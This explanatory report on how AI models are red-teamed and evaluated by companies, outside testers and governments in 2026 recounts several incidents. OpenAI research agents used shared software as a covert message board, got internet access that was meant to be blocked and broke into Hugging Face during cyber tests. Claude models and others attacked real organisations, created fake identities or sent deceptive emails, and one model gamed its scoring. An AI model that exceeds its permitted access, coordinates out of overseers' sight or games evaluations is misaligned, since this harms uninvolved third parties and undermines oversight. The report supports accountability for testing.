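Companies often use their models before selling them, and some models never go on sale. In 2026 several of these models harmed people outside the companies that built them.

OpenAI's account begins in May, when it was training several research models it did not intend to release. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in shared internal software. By 26 May an agent had gained internet access, which OpenAI had meant to block. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 4 July the agents' activity took the shared software out of service, and the people who led the repair did not know agents had been using it as a message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

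One evaluation set the agents 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. Agents that got stuck began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. Starting on 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Some agents recognised that this was wrong and stopped, while others carried on. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI's investigators connected it to the company's agents.

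OpenAI had run these tests without the safeguards that protect its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. It also was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model that did most of the damage (OpenAI, 2026). Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months earlier.

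The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

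| Model | Did the company intend to release it? | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | No | Its agents broke into Hugging Face, with a smaller part played by the GPT-5.6 Sol model |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | It attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and got into a security company's database |
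| Anthropic's internal research model | No | It broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, in a later version | It broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task |

Such incidents are easy to miss. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer reading 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts afterwards, and it admits that its monitoring had missed "above all" evaluations run by other organisations.

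Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it blamed the incidents mainly on its test setup, because Claude had apparently believed that the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards carrying on and that its behaviour was reckless. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The company's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules.

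Other testers had similar problems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems after Irregular made a setup error. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access.

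### Why a promise about releases did not help

The White House red-teaming commitment of July 2023 applies to major public releases. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it could have met the commitment's terms without testing that model.

For the Claude models that Anthropic did release, the promise failed in another way, because the tests themselves caused the harm. Anthropic regularly runs these hacking exercises before a release to find out what a model can do. A company that breaks into a stranger's database during a test has arguably kept its promise, since it did test the model before releasing it.

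The Seoul commitments, the EU code and the 2026 accord all extend to the training stage, but the US government's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 may still leave out models that companies never plan to launch. Nolan reported that officials want companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible. Theo Bearman of IAPS, a think tank, has argued that the government should explicitly consider internal models when it decides which ones to cover.

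Both companies have tightened their own rules. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools during an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. Anthropic asks outside testers to check that each exercise is solvable and to state which systems are off limits. It also asks them to start by having the model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision and with no internet connection. This red-teams the test environment itself, which seems a sensible precaution for any model that can hack. However, companies could relax these rules as easily as they adopted them.

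### Severe misuse and everyday harm

The Seoul commitments dropped discrimination from the areas that companies had promised to red team in 2023. There is a good case for concentrating on severe risks, because very few people can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon. If a company can get a virologist for only 20 days, it should not use 10 of them to test for less severe risks.

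The possible harm from weapons is also much larger and harder to reverse than the harm from everyday failures. If the bank's chatbot starts insulting customers, they will complain and the bank can switch it off the same afternoon, but nobody can recall a pathogen. Journalists, academics and ordinary users can also find many everyday failures after a system is released, but few of them have the knowledge to investigate weapons risks.

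But small harms can add up when a product has enough users. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people, for an expected toll of 100 deaths. Suppose it also advises 50 million people about their medicines, and one in a million dies as a result, for a toll of 50. The attack looks worse on these invented numbers. The medical advice would look worse if the chance of the attack were 1 in 100,000, and nobody knows such probabilities to within a factor of ten.

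The scarcity argument is also weaker than it appears, because the two kinds of testing mostly need different people. The virologist's 20 days should go to viruses, but that is no reason to leave out a pharmacist or a debt adviser, who could contribute little to that work. The two kinds of testing still compete for money and engineers' time, but a large developer can probably do both.

Even a focus on severe risks can be too narrow. The US framework was designed with advanced hacking abilities in mind. Brianna Rosen of IAPS wants officials to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, and the ability to speed up AI research, when they decide which models to cover. Otherwise, the government might not notice other dangers until they had caused harm.

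Red teaming is poorly suited to finding some everyday harms. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a system's immediate outputs from the longer-term effects of using it, such as changes in people's behaviour or jobs. If a student has a chatbot write all her essays for a year, every essay might be accurate and harmless, but she could still end the year unable to write one herself. A red team reading the transcripts would find nothing to flag. Finding this kind of harm requires following real users over time, so a company that relies on red teaming alone will miss it even if it hires more testers.

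### Languages and cultures

Majumdar and colleagues reported in 2025 that most testing was still limited to English and that most red teamers employed by AI companies had little expertise in languages, culture, history, law or ethics. Schwartz and colleagues describe similar criticism of benchmarks for concentrating on English and failing to reflect cultural nuance.

A company can test a model in many languages and still learn very little about how well its safeguards work in most of them. Suppose a company truthfully reports testing in 26 languages, but 9,500 of its 10,000 attempts to defeat the safeguards were in English. The other 500 were spread evenly over the remaining 25 languages, which is 20 attempts each. If a jailbreak works once in every 50 attempts, the testers are almost certain to see it in English but have only about a 33% chance of seeing it in, say, Yoruba.

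Microsoft found that refusals carried over from English to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but they may not carry over as well to the many languages with far less online text for a model to learn from. The automatic grader may also be less accurate in those languages, and could pass harmful answers that it would have caught in English.

Translation has become cheap, so AI developers should find it fairly easy to test in more languages. Testing for culturally specific harms is harder, because testers may not recognise a harm even when they understand every word. Suppose an Indian employer asks a chatbot to rank job applicants, and it keeps marking down people whose surnames suggest a lower caste. A tester from Ohio could read the rankings in English and see nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the developer needs a tester who knows which surnames are associated with which castes.

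### Models that others can alter

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model, run it privately and change it. A red team can test only the versions available at the time, and users may soon be running quite different ones.

An open-weight model may refuse 99 out of 100 requests for help with a nerve agent during testing, but someone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing, and the test result then no longer applies. The developer also cannot see this person's requests, ban their account or take the model back. It is more useful to test how much help the model could give without its refusals, which the developer can do before release by removing them itself. The developer cannot test every later change, though, since other people may also add knowledge that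 the model lacked when it was tested.

AISI accepts in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that people run on their own machines. It therefore also wants platforms that host models to look for misuse and control access. This would make altered models harder to find but would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

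Openness also helps defenders. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without asking permission, and Hugging Face used open models that it ran itself to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. But open-weight models still need testing before release, and that testing matters more because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. It is therefore odd that the US framework appears to exclude them. Nolan notes that they include the models that most worry the US government, from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

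Governments can also act against the people who alter models. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. In August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked this offence as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

### Material that is illegal to generate

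Some tests can be illegal. UK law bans creating or possessing child sexual abuse imagery for any purpose. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that a tester could therefore commit an offence if an image generator produces such imagery during a test. According to AISI, most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. For example, a company could search its training data for abuse images, but it would still not know whether a determined user could get the finished model to make one.

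The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, reported 426 cases involving AI in 2025 by mid-November, up from 199 in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

The UK decided to let selected organisations run the tests. The government proposed the change in November 2025 as an amendment to a policing bill, which became law on 29 April 2026 (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*). Under the scheme described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers first draw up regulations, which Parliament must approve. The Secretary of State can then authorise particular testers, who may include AI developers, charities and government staff. The regulations can give these testers a defence to the offences involved in producing illegal material during a test.

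The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of people who have not consented. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult experts on preventing leaks, limiting what testers may do and protecting their wellbeing. These controls matter because a careless test could create the material the law is meant to suppress.

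The bill's passage did not in itself authorise anyone, because the defence depends on the regulations. The scheme also does not require companies to apply. Digital Watch reported that the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory. The charity's argument is strong, because a company that would rather not know what its image generator can do may never apply. The UK defence also does not protect testers under other countries' laws, so a developer with testers in several countries might be able to run the test only in its British office.

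## How independent are the outside testers?

An outside tester can be independent of a developer in some ways and dependent on it in others. An unpaid consultant may see only the records the company selects, while a highly paid one may be free to publish everything. The EU code defines independence by financial, operational and management ties, but the other codes don't define it. To judge independence in a particular engagement, it helps to ask who selects the tester, who pays, which version of the model the tester can use, how long the test lasts, who sees the logs, and who decides what to publish.

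OpenAI and the organisations that test its models have published enough of their terms to answer most of these questions. Other developers may offer better or worse terms.

### Three testers compared

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the contracts the company's outside testers sign, and a hired contractor would probably work under similar terms. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, sent three researchers to OpenAI to study how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and described its own terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An uninvited researcher might be a student who tries to jailbreak a chatbot through an ordinary account.

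| Question | Contractor under OpenAI's 2025 terms | METR at OpenAI in 2026 | Uninvited researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody |
| Who pays? | OpenAI, in money, free use of its models or both | No fee, but OpenAI provided free use of its models | The researcher or a funder |
| Which version can the tester use? | Usually one meant for release, with deeper access if the test needs it | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that did most of the damage | The public product |
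| How long does it last? | Depends on the contract | Six days on site | As long as the account stays open |
| Who sees the logs? | Some testers see the model's reasoning | METR saw about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied | The researcher sees only what a customer sees |
| Who decides what to publish? | OpenAI must approve it in writing | METR, but OpenAI could remove non-public information | The researcher, at the risk of a ban or a lawsuit |

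The student has the most freedom but the least access. METR had much more access to the evidence, but it had to accept OpenAI's limits on what it could study and publish.

### Choosing and paying the tester

A developer that selects its own testers may favour those who find little, even without bad faith, because most companies prefer to work again with people they got on with. Testers who refuse a fee can still depend on developers. METR relies on good relationships with them, and it knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledges that these concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

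The company may also help choose the questions. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested the one about whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the company had investigated it properly. It also excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards in training and their later intrusion into more of OpenAI's own systems. METR could therefore explain in detail what the agents had done, but could not judge how well the company had handled the incident.

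OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the results. This prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but a contractor who hopes for more work still has a reason to soften criticism. Government testers avoid this problem because taxpayers fund them.

METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 in free credits in six days. Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short chunks of text), so METR had AI models read most of the material. OpenAI raised METR's rate limit for this work from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

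The credits a developer gives outside testers can determine how much they find. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking evaluation by the UK's AISI in which a model performed up to 59% better when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 100 million, and performance was still improving at 100 million. A tester whose credits ran out at 10 million would have underestimated the model, and a developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by giving testers too few credits. A fund that several developers paid into, and none controlled, could cover these costs instead.

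### What testers get to see

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models it intends to release. It provides deeper access, such as a helpful-only model, when it considers this necessary. For GPT-5, testers in cybersecurity and biosafety used versions with and without safeguards. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors of o3 both early versions and final release candidates. Testers could therefore check whether their early findings still applied.

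Testers also need enough time. METR had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that with more work it would have gotten higher performance from the models. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much extra time can matter. METR was originally going to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited it back for two more days after METR asked how the data had been put together, and for another two after METR pointed out that the data were incomplete. On the first two visits METR worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third it received a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, METR would have based its report on less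 than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually examined. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, but METR had no right to require the extra time.

METR could not run the deactivated internal model, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers could not either. METR could read what the model had done but could not test it in a new situation, for example to see whether a clearer warning would have stopped the model.

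Logs record what a model did in a test and often its written reasoning, and reviewing them can greatly change the result. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had gamed the scoring in some of its successes, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

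Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might lead the company to restrict it. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, which makes its correct answers less reassuring. The scores alone would not have revealed either problem.

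The company may also be able to read the tester's logs and patch the model against an attack in progress. The EU code forbids this unless the tester agrees, while OpenAI offers not to retain testers' data "where needed". A student with an ordinary account usually has no such arrangement.

### Who decides what the public learns

According to extracts from OpenAI's contracts, a tester may publish non-commercial research only after the company has reviewed it and approved it in writing. OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidential information and check the facts, and METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports after such a review. But the extracts do not limit OpenAI to those two reasons for refusing approval.

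They also define confidential information broadly. It includes anything a tester discovers by using a model that is not public on the proposed publication date, and this applies to individual versions of a model. Suppose a tester finds in June that an early version explains how to make a nerve agent, and OpenAI retrains the model and releases a safer version in August. On a literal reading, the June finding stays confidential because OpenAI never released the version that produced it. In one extract, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, but customers may be using another model by then.

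Another extract from the contract makes its terms confidential. A contractor bound by it could not tell readers how much control OpenAI had over the work unless OpenAI agreed, so readers might think the report was more independent than it was.

METR has had more freedom to explain itself. In 2025 it reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight gpt-oss models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had asked outsiders to examine its methods rather than repeat the tests, which required computing facilities that few organisations have. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but that METR had removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the published paper with an earlier draft to help show how OpenAI had followed up a recommendation to make its risk thresholds clearer. OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Readers lost some evidence about whether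 OpenAI had acted on advice, but METR told them that it had cut something and why.

For the Hugging Face report, METR and OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the main terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments. Corrections of fact are harmless, but changes of tone are harder to assess because readers cannot compare the drafts.

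A short statement on the report's first page helps with this problem. In it, METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the cuts the report notes. If METR and OpenAI had not agreed on how to describe an important cut, METR could still have used the statement to disclose that there was one. OpenAI could therefore keep an important fact secret, but could not easily hide that it had done so. Any outside tester could ask for the same arrangement, which would burden the developer very little.

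### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. A criminal who stole a tester's password to a helpful-only model could use the model to plan an attack. Detailed records of a model's reasoning could help a competitor copy the model. A report that included a working jailbreak for questions about nerve agents would put the public at risk.

Testers can reduce the risk of theft by working on the developer's premises and using its equipment, as METR did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this "embedded" approach allows deeper access under stronger security controls. However, it gives the company more practical power over the tester, since the company runs the building and the computers. The agreement should therefore set out in advance what testers can see and how they can challenge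 a refusal.

Trade secrets justify removing particular details from a public report, but not keeping them from everyone, because a regulator or a board committee can read the full version in confidence. Factual accuracy is a weak reason to give a company a veto, because the company can point out a mistake and publish its own reply if the tester disagrees.

For dangerous findings, both sides can agree beforehand on when to publish. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, promises developers advance notice of serious security flaws when this is likely to reduce harm. These flaws include universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request. The policy puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. This distinction is useful because criminals can do little with a finding that a chatbot flatters lonely people, though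 it may embarrass the developer.

The policy follows AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the standard, requires evaluators to have a public policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. With such rules in place, a developer does not need to approve every report to keep dangerous recipes out of them.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

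A student who tests whether a chatbot will help make a nerve agent has to type the same requests a terrorist would. The company may automatically close her account, and she may worry that it will sue her for breaking its terms of use. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that companies voluntarily promise researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect good-faith, public-interest research from legal action if the researcher follows established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities. The technical one would protect researchers doing the same work from account bans.

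An outside tester needs the developer to promise both not to sue her and not to close her account, because either promise is of little use without the other.

According to Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of the legal safe harbour is that the company must not be the sole judge of who acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. Under such a policy, researchers cannot be sure they are protected until the company has seen their findings, so they have a reason to avoid topics that might annoy it.

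The main objection is that criminals can also call themselves researchers. This is less of a problem for the legal promise, because a court can look at what someone did with the results. It is a harder problem for the technical promise, because the company has to decide whether someone is a real researcher while they are still asking about, for example, nerve agents. Universities could vouch for their own researchers, but independent hackers, who have found many of the flaws in ordinary software, would need another way to qualify.

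*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) covers what should happen after an outsider finds a flaw. It proposes standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that cover more than traditional security, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared infrastructure matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Without it, a researcher whose jailbreak affects eight companies might have to find the right contact at each one and fill in a different form each time. She would probably report the flaw to only one company, leaving the other seven exposed.

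Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. The safe harbour in the EU code includes both the legal and the technical promise, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI have signed the chapter that contains it. The safe harbour covers only evaluators who meet the code's conditions, so it may not help a student working alone.

OpenAI has a bug bounty for safety problems as well as traditional security flaws. It accepts reports that an attacker's text can hijack someone else's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold keeps out flukes, but it also excludes some attacks that would be useful to a criminal. An attack that works 40% of the time has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The programme covers only OpenAI's products, so it does not provide the shared reporting that *In-House Evaluation Is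 Not Enough* recommends.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) looked at ten US state bills on frontier AI and found no safe harbour for security research that uses AI. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, but they could still affect research. For example, a Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists. A security consultant who asks a chatbot to help find security flaws in a client's network can look much like an attacker, so a cautious developer may block both.

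### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside testers also depend on the company's employees. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped it understand the agents' behaviour and how the company had compiled its data. In October 2026 a dispute over three dismissals raised the question of how freely employees can have such conversations.

The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

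OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, broke clear policies and destroyed the trust their work required. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

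Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company had been working out its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them.

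Balesni says he had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI models. According to the letter, he understood that senior staff supported this, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says she had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to a news site about how hard OpenAI's newer models might be to monitor.

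The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. An employee could break a rule about confidential information while doing authorised work with an evaluator, especially if the company was still writing the rules. OpenAI has not published its evidence or identified the rules it thinks the researchers broke, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair. Wang's dismissal does not seem to involve METR, which suggests the three cases may not have a single explanation.

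The dismissals could make outside testing harder even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know what she may tell METR will probably tell it less, and METR may not realise what it is missing. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Rules that everyone can read would also help OpenAI, because they are easier to enforce.

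### Evaluators inside the company

The three researchers also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators less access. OpenAI did not end the work. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations whose staff would work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

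How much access testers should get is more disputed. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman was responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access that Transluce, one of the four, will get. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one used only internally, and can read the models' reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused and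 how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings. This is better than a contractor's right to ask for written approval, because someone other than the project's managers can hear the dispute. However, the committee is not neutral, because it is part of OpenAI's governance.

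The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. METR's terms were less restrictive on this point and allowed it to publish a detailed account in August of how an internal model had behaved. If Transluce found that a newer internal model was just as reckless, it could tell OpenAI and the board committee but not Hugging Face or any other company that might be the next target.

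Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and praised the choice of partners, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI instead presents it as fulfilling the White House accord. It may well do so, since the accord's terms are weaker than Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

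GovAI recommends more ambitious, continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate disputes. The assessments should cover at least how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and how well aligned its models are. Between them, OpenAI's four partners will look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which covers much of this list. Continuity is probably the most valuable thing missing, because testers on a six-week visit cannot see what happens after they leave.

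### Who may audit under the White House accord?

The six companies that signed the accord agreed to engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026. However, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define independence, set qualifications for assessors or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

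Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. The firm would be judging its own work, but the accord doesn't rule this out. A firm could also agree to examine only a few minor controls and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods, and independent checks on the quality of auditors' work. She also wants each report to state what the auditor left out.

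Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also wants rules for auditors. According to Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a credible market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting those who do the work properly.

Both firms have a commercial interest in the answer. Schellman, Desai's firm, sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses, and strict accreditation rules would bring such firms more business. They have identified a real gap, but their remedies need more scrutiny. Rules that allowed only accredited audit firms to do the work might exclude METR or a university laboratory while admitting a firm that can confirm that a filter is switched on but does not know how to bypass it.

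Desai accepts that assessments need people who understand models and attacks as well as people who understand controls and evidence. She cites a new service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the company AIUC. The service combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. She also warns that assessments could become too expensive for smaller developers, and so argues that the requirements should depend on the risk.

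GovAI's proposals come from researchers rather than audit firms. They focus on what assessors can see and report, and would not by themselves settle who is qualified to be an assessor. AEF-1 covers the conditions for an independent evaluation, but it comes from evaluators, who have an interest in getting more access.

Companies could start with disclosure while these groups argue over qualifications. Each auditor's report could state who selected the auditor, what share of its income came from the developer, which models it examined, how long it had, which records it requested but did not get, and what the developer removed from the report. Suppose one auditor spent four days reading documents and earned 60% of its income from the developer, while another spent eight weeks attacking the safeguards and took no fee. Under the accord, both developers could announce that they had passed an independent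 assessment. The disclosures would help customers see which assessment deserved more trust.

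## What do governments test under voluntary agreements?

Some governments test frontier models with their own staff. The UK set up AISI in November 2023, and ten other countries have since created similar bodies. The American one was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that replaced the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

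These testers need a developer's models, though not its money. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model.

### Why a developer would agree

Governments have information that companies are not allowed to see. If a model describes how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a government scientist with the right clearance can check whether the answer includes a step missing from the public literature. The scientist can then warn the developer that the answer is dangerous without identifying the step. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) similarly argues that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for models whose abilities may be new.

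Government testers can also be very skilled. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Other national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect.

A government test can also reassure customers. When Microsoft announced agreements with CAISI and AISI in May 2026, it wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation* that rigorous testing was essential to building trust in advanced AI. A hospital choosing a model may well trust a government laboratory more than the company selling the model, but it gains little if it cannot find out what the laboratory tested or found.

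### From access to feedback

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments and after release.

Government testers examine both what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes a partnership that covers both, along with research on how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Only the work on safeguards is necessarily red teaming, since testers can measure a model's abilities with a benchmark.

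Testing a hypothetical model, Alder 5, might take a month. In the first two weeks, testers use a version that never refuses and measure whether it can break into a simulated company network. In the next two, they search the nearly finished product for a jailbreak that would let any user make it do the same. They report any jailbreak privately, the developer adds a filter, and the testers attack again if there is time. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer could also launch on schedule without fixing the jailbreak.

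AISI's cyber evaluations of July 2026 taught developers something important about their models, but they also led to the 19 unauthorised actions against real targets and affected strangers who had not agreed to take part. AISI had turned off important cyber safeguards. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reports that the models tried to manipulate real people who maintain software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that GitHub confirmed the models had broken its terms of service. AISI attributes the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but does not fully understand why the models turned to real targets. It is now building network controls and live monitoring.

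In the United States, experts from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", so a developer decides what to change.

Testing continues, but the American public now learns less about the results. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, citing national security, according to Mahasenan (2026) in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*. The instruction may not cover foreign models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released about a week after the instruction. Customers comparing American and Chinese models could therefore find government evaluations only for the Chinese ones.

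### How the American agreements changed

MeriTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, under President Biden. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but kept the agreements, and in July 2025 his administration promised to work with companies to check models for national security risks.

This became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software and at first declined to release it publicly. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* called this a policy shift from the administration's previous hands-off approach.

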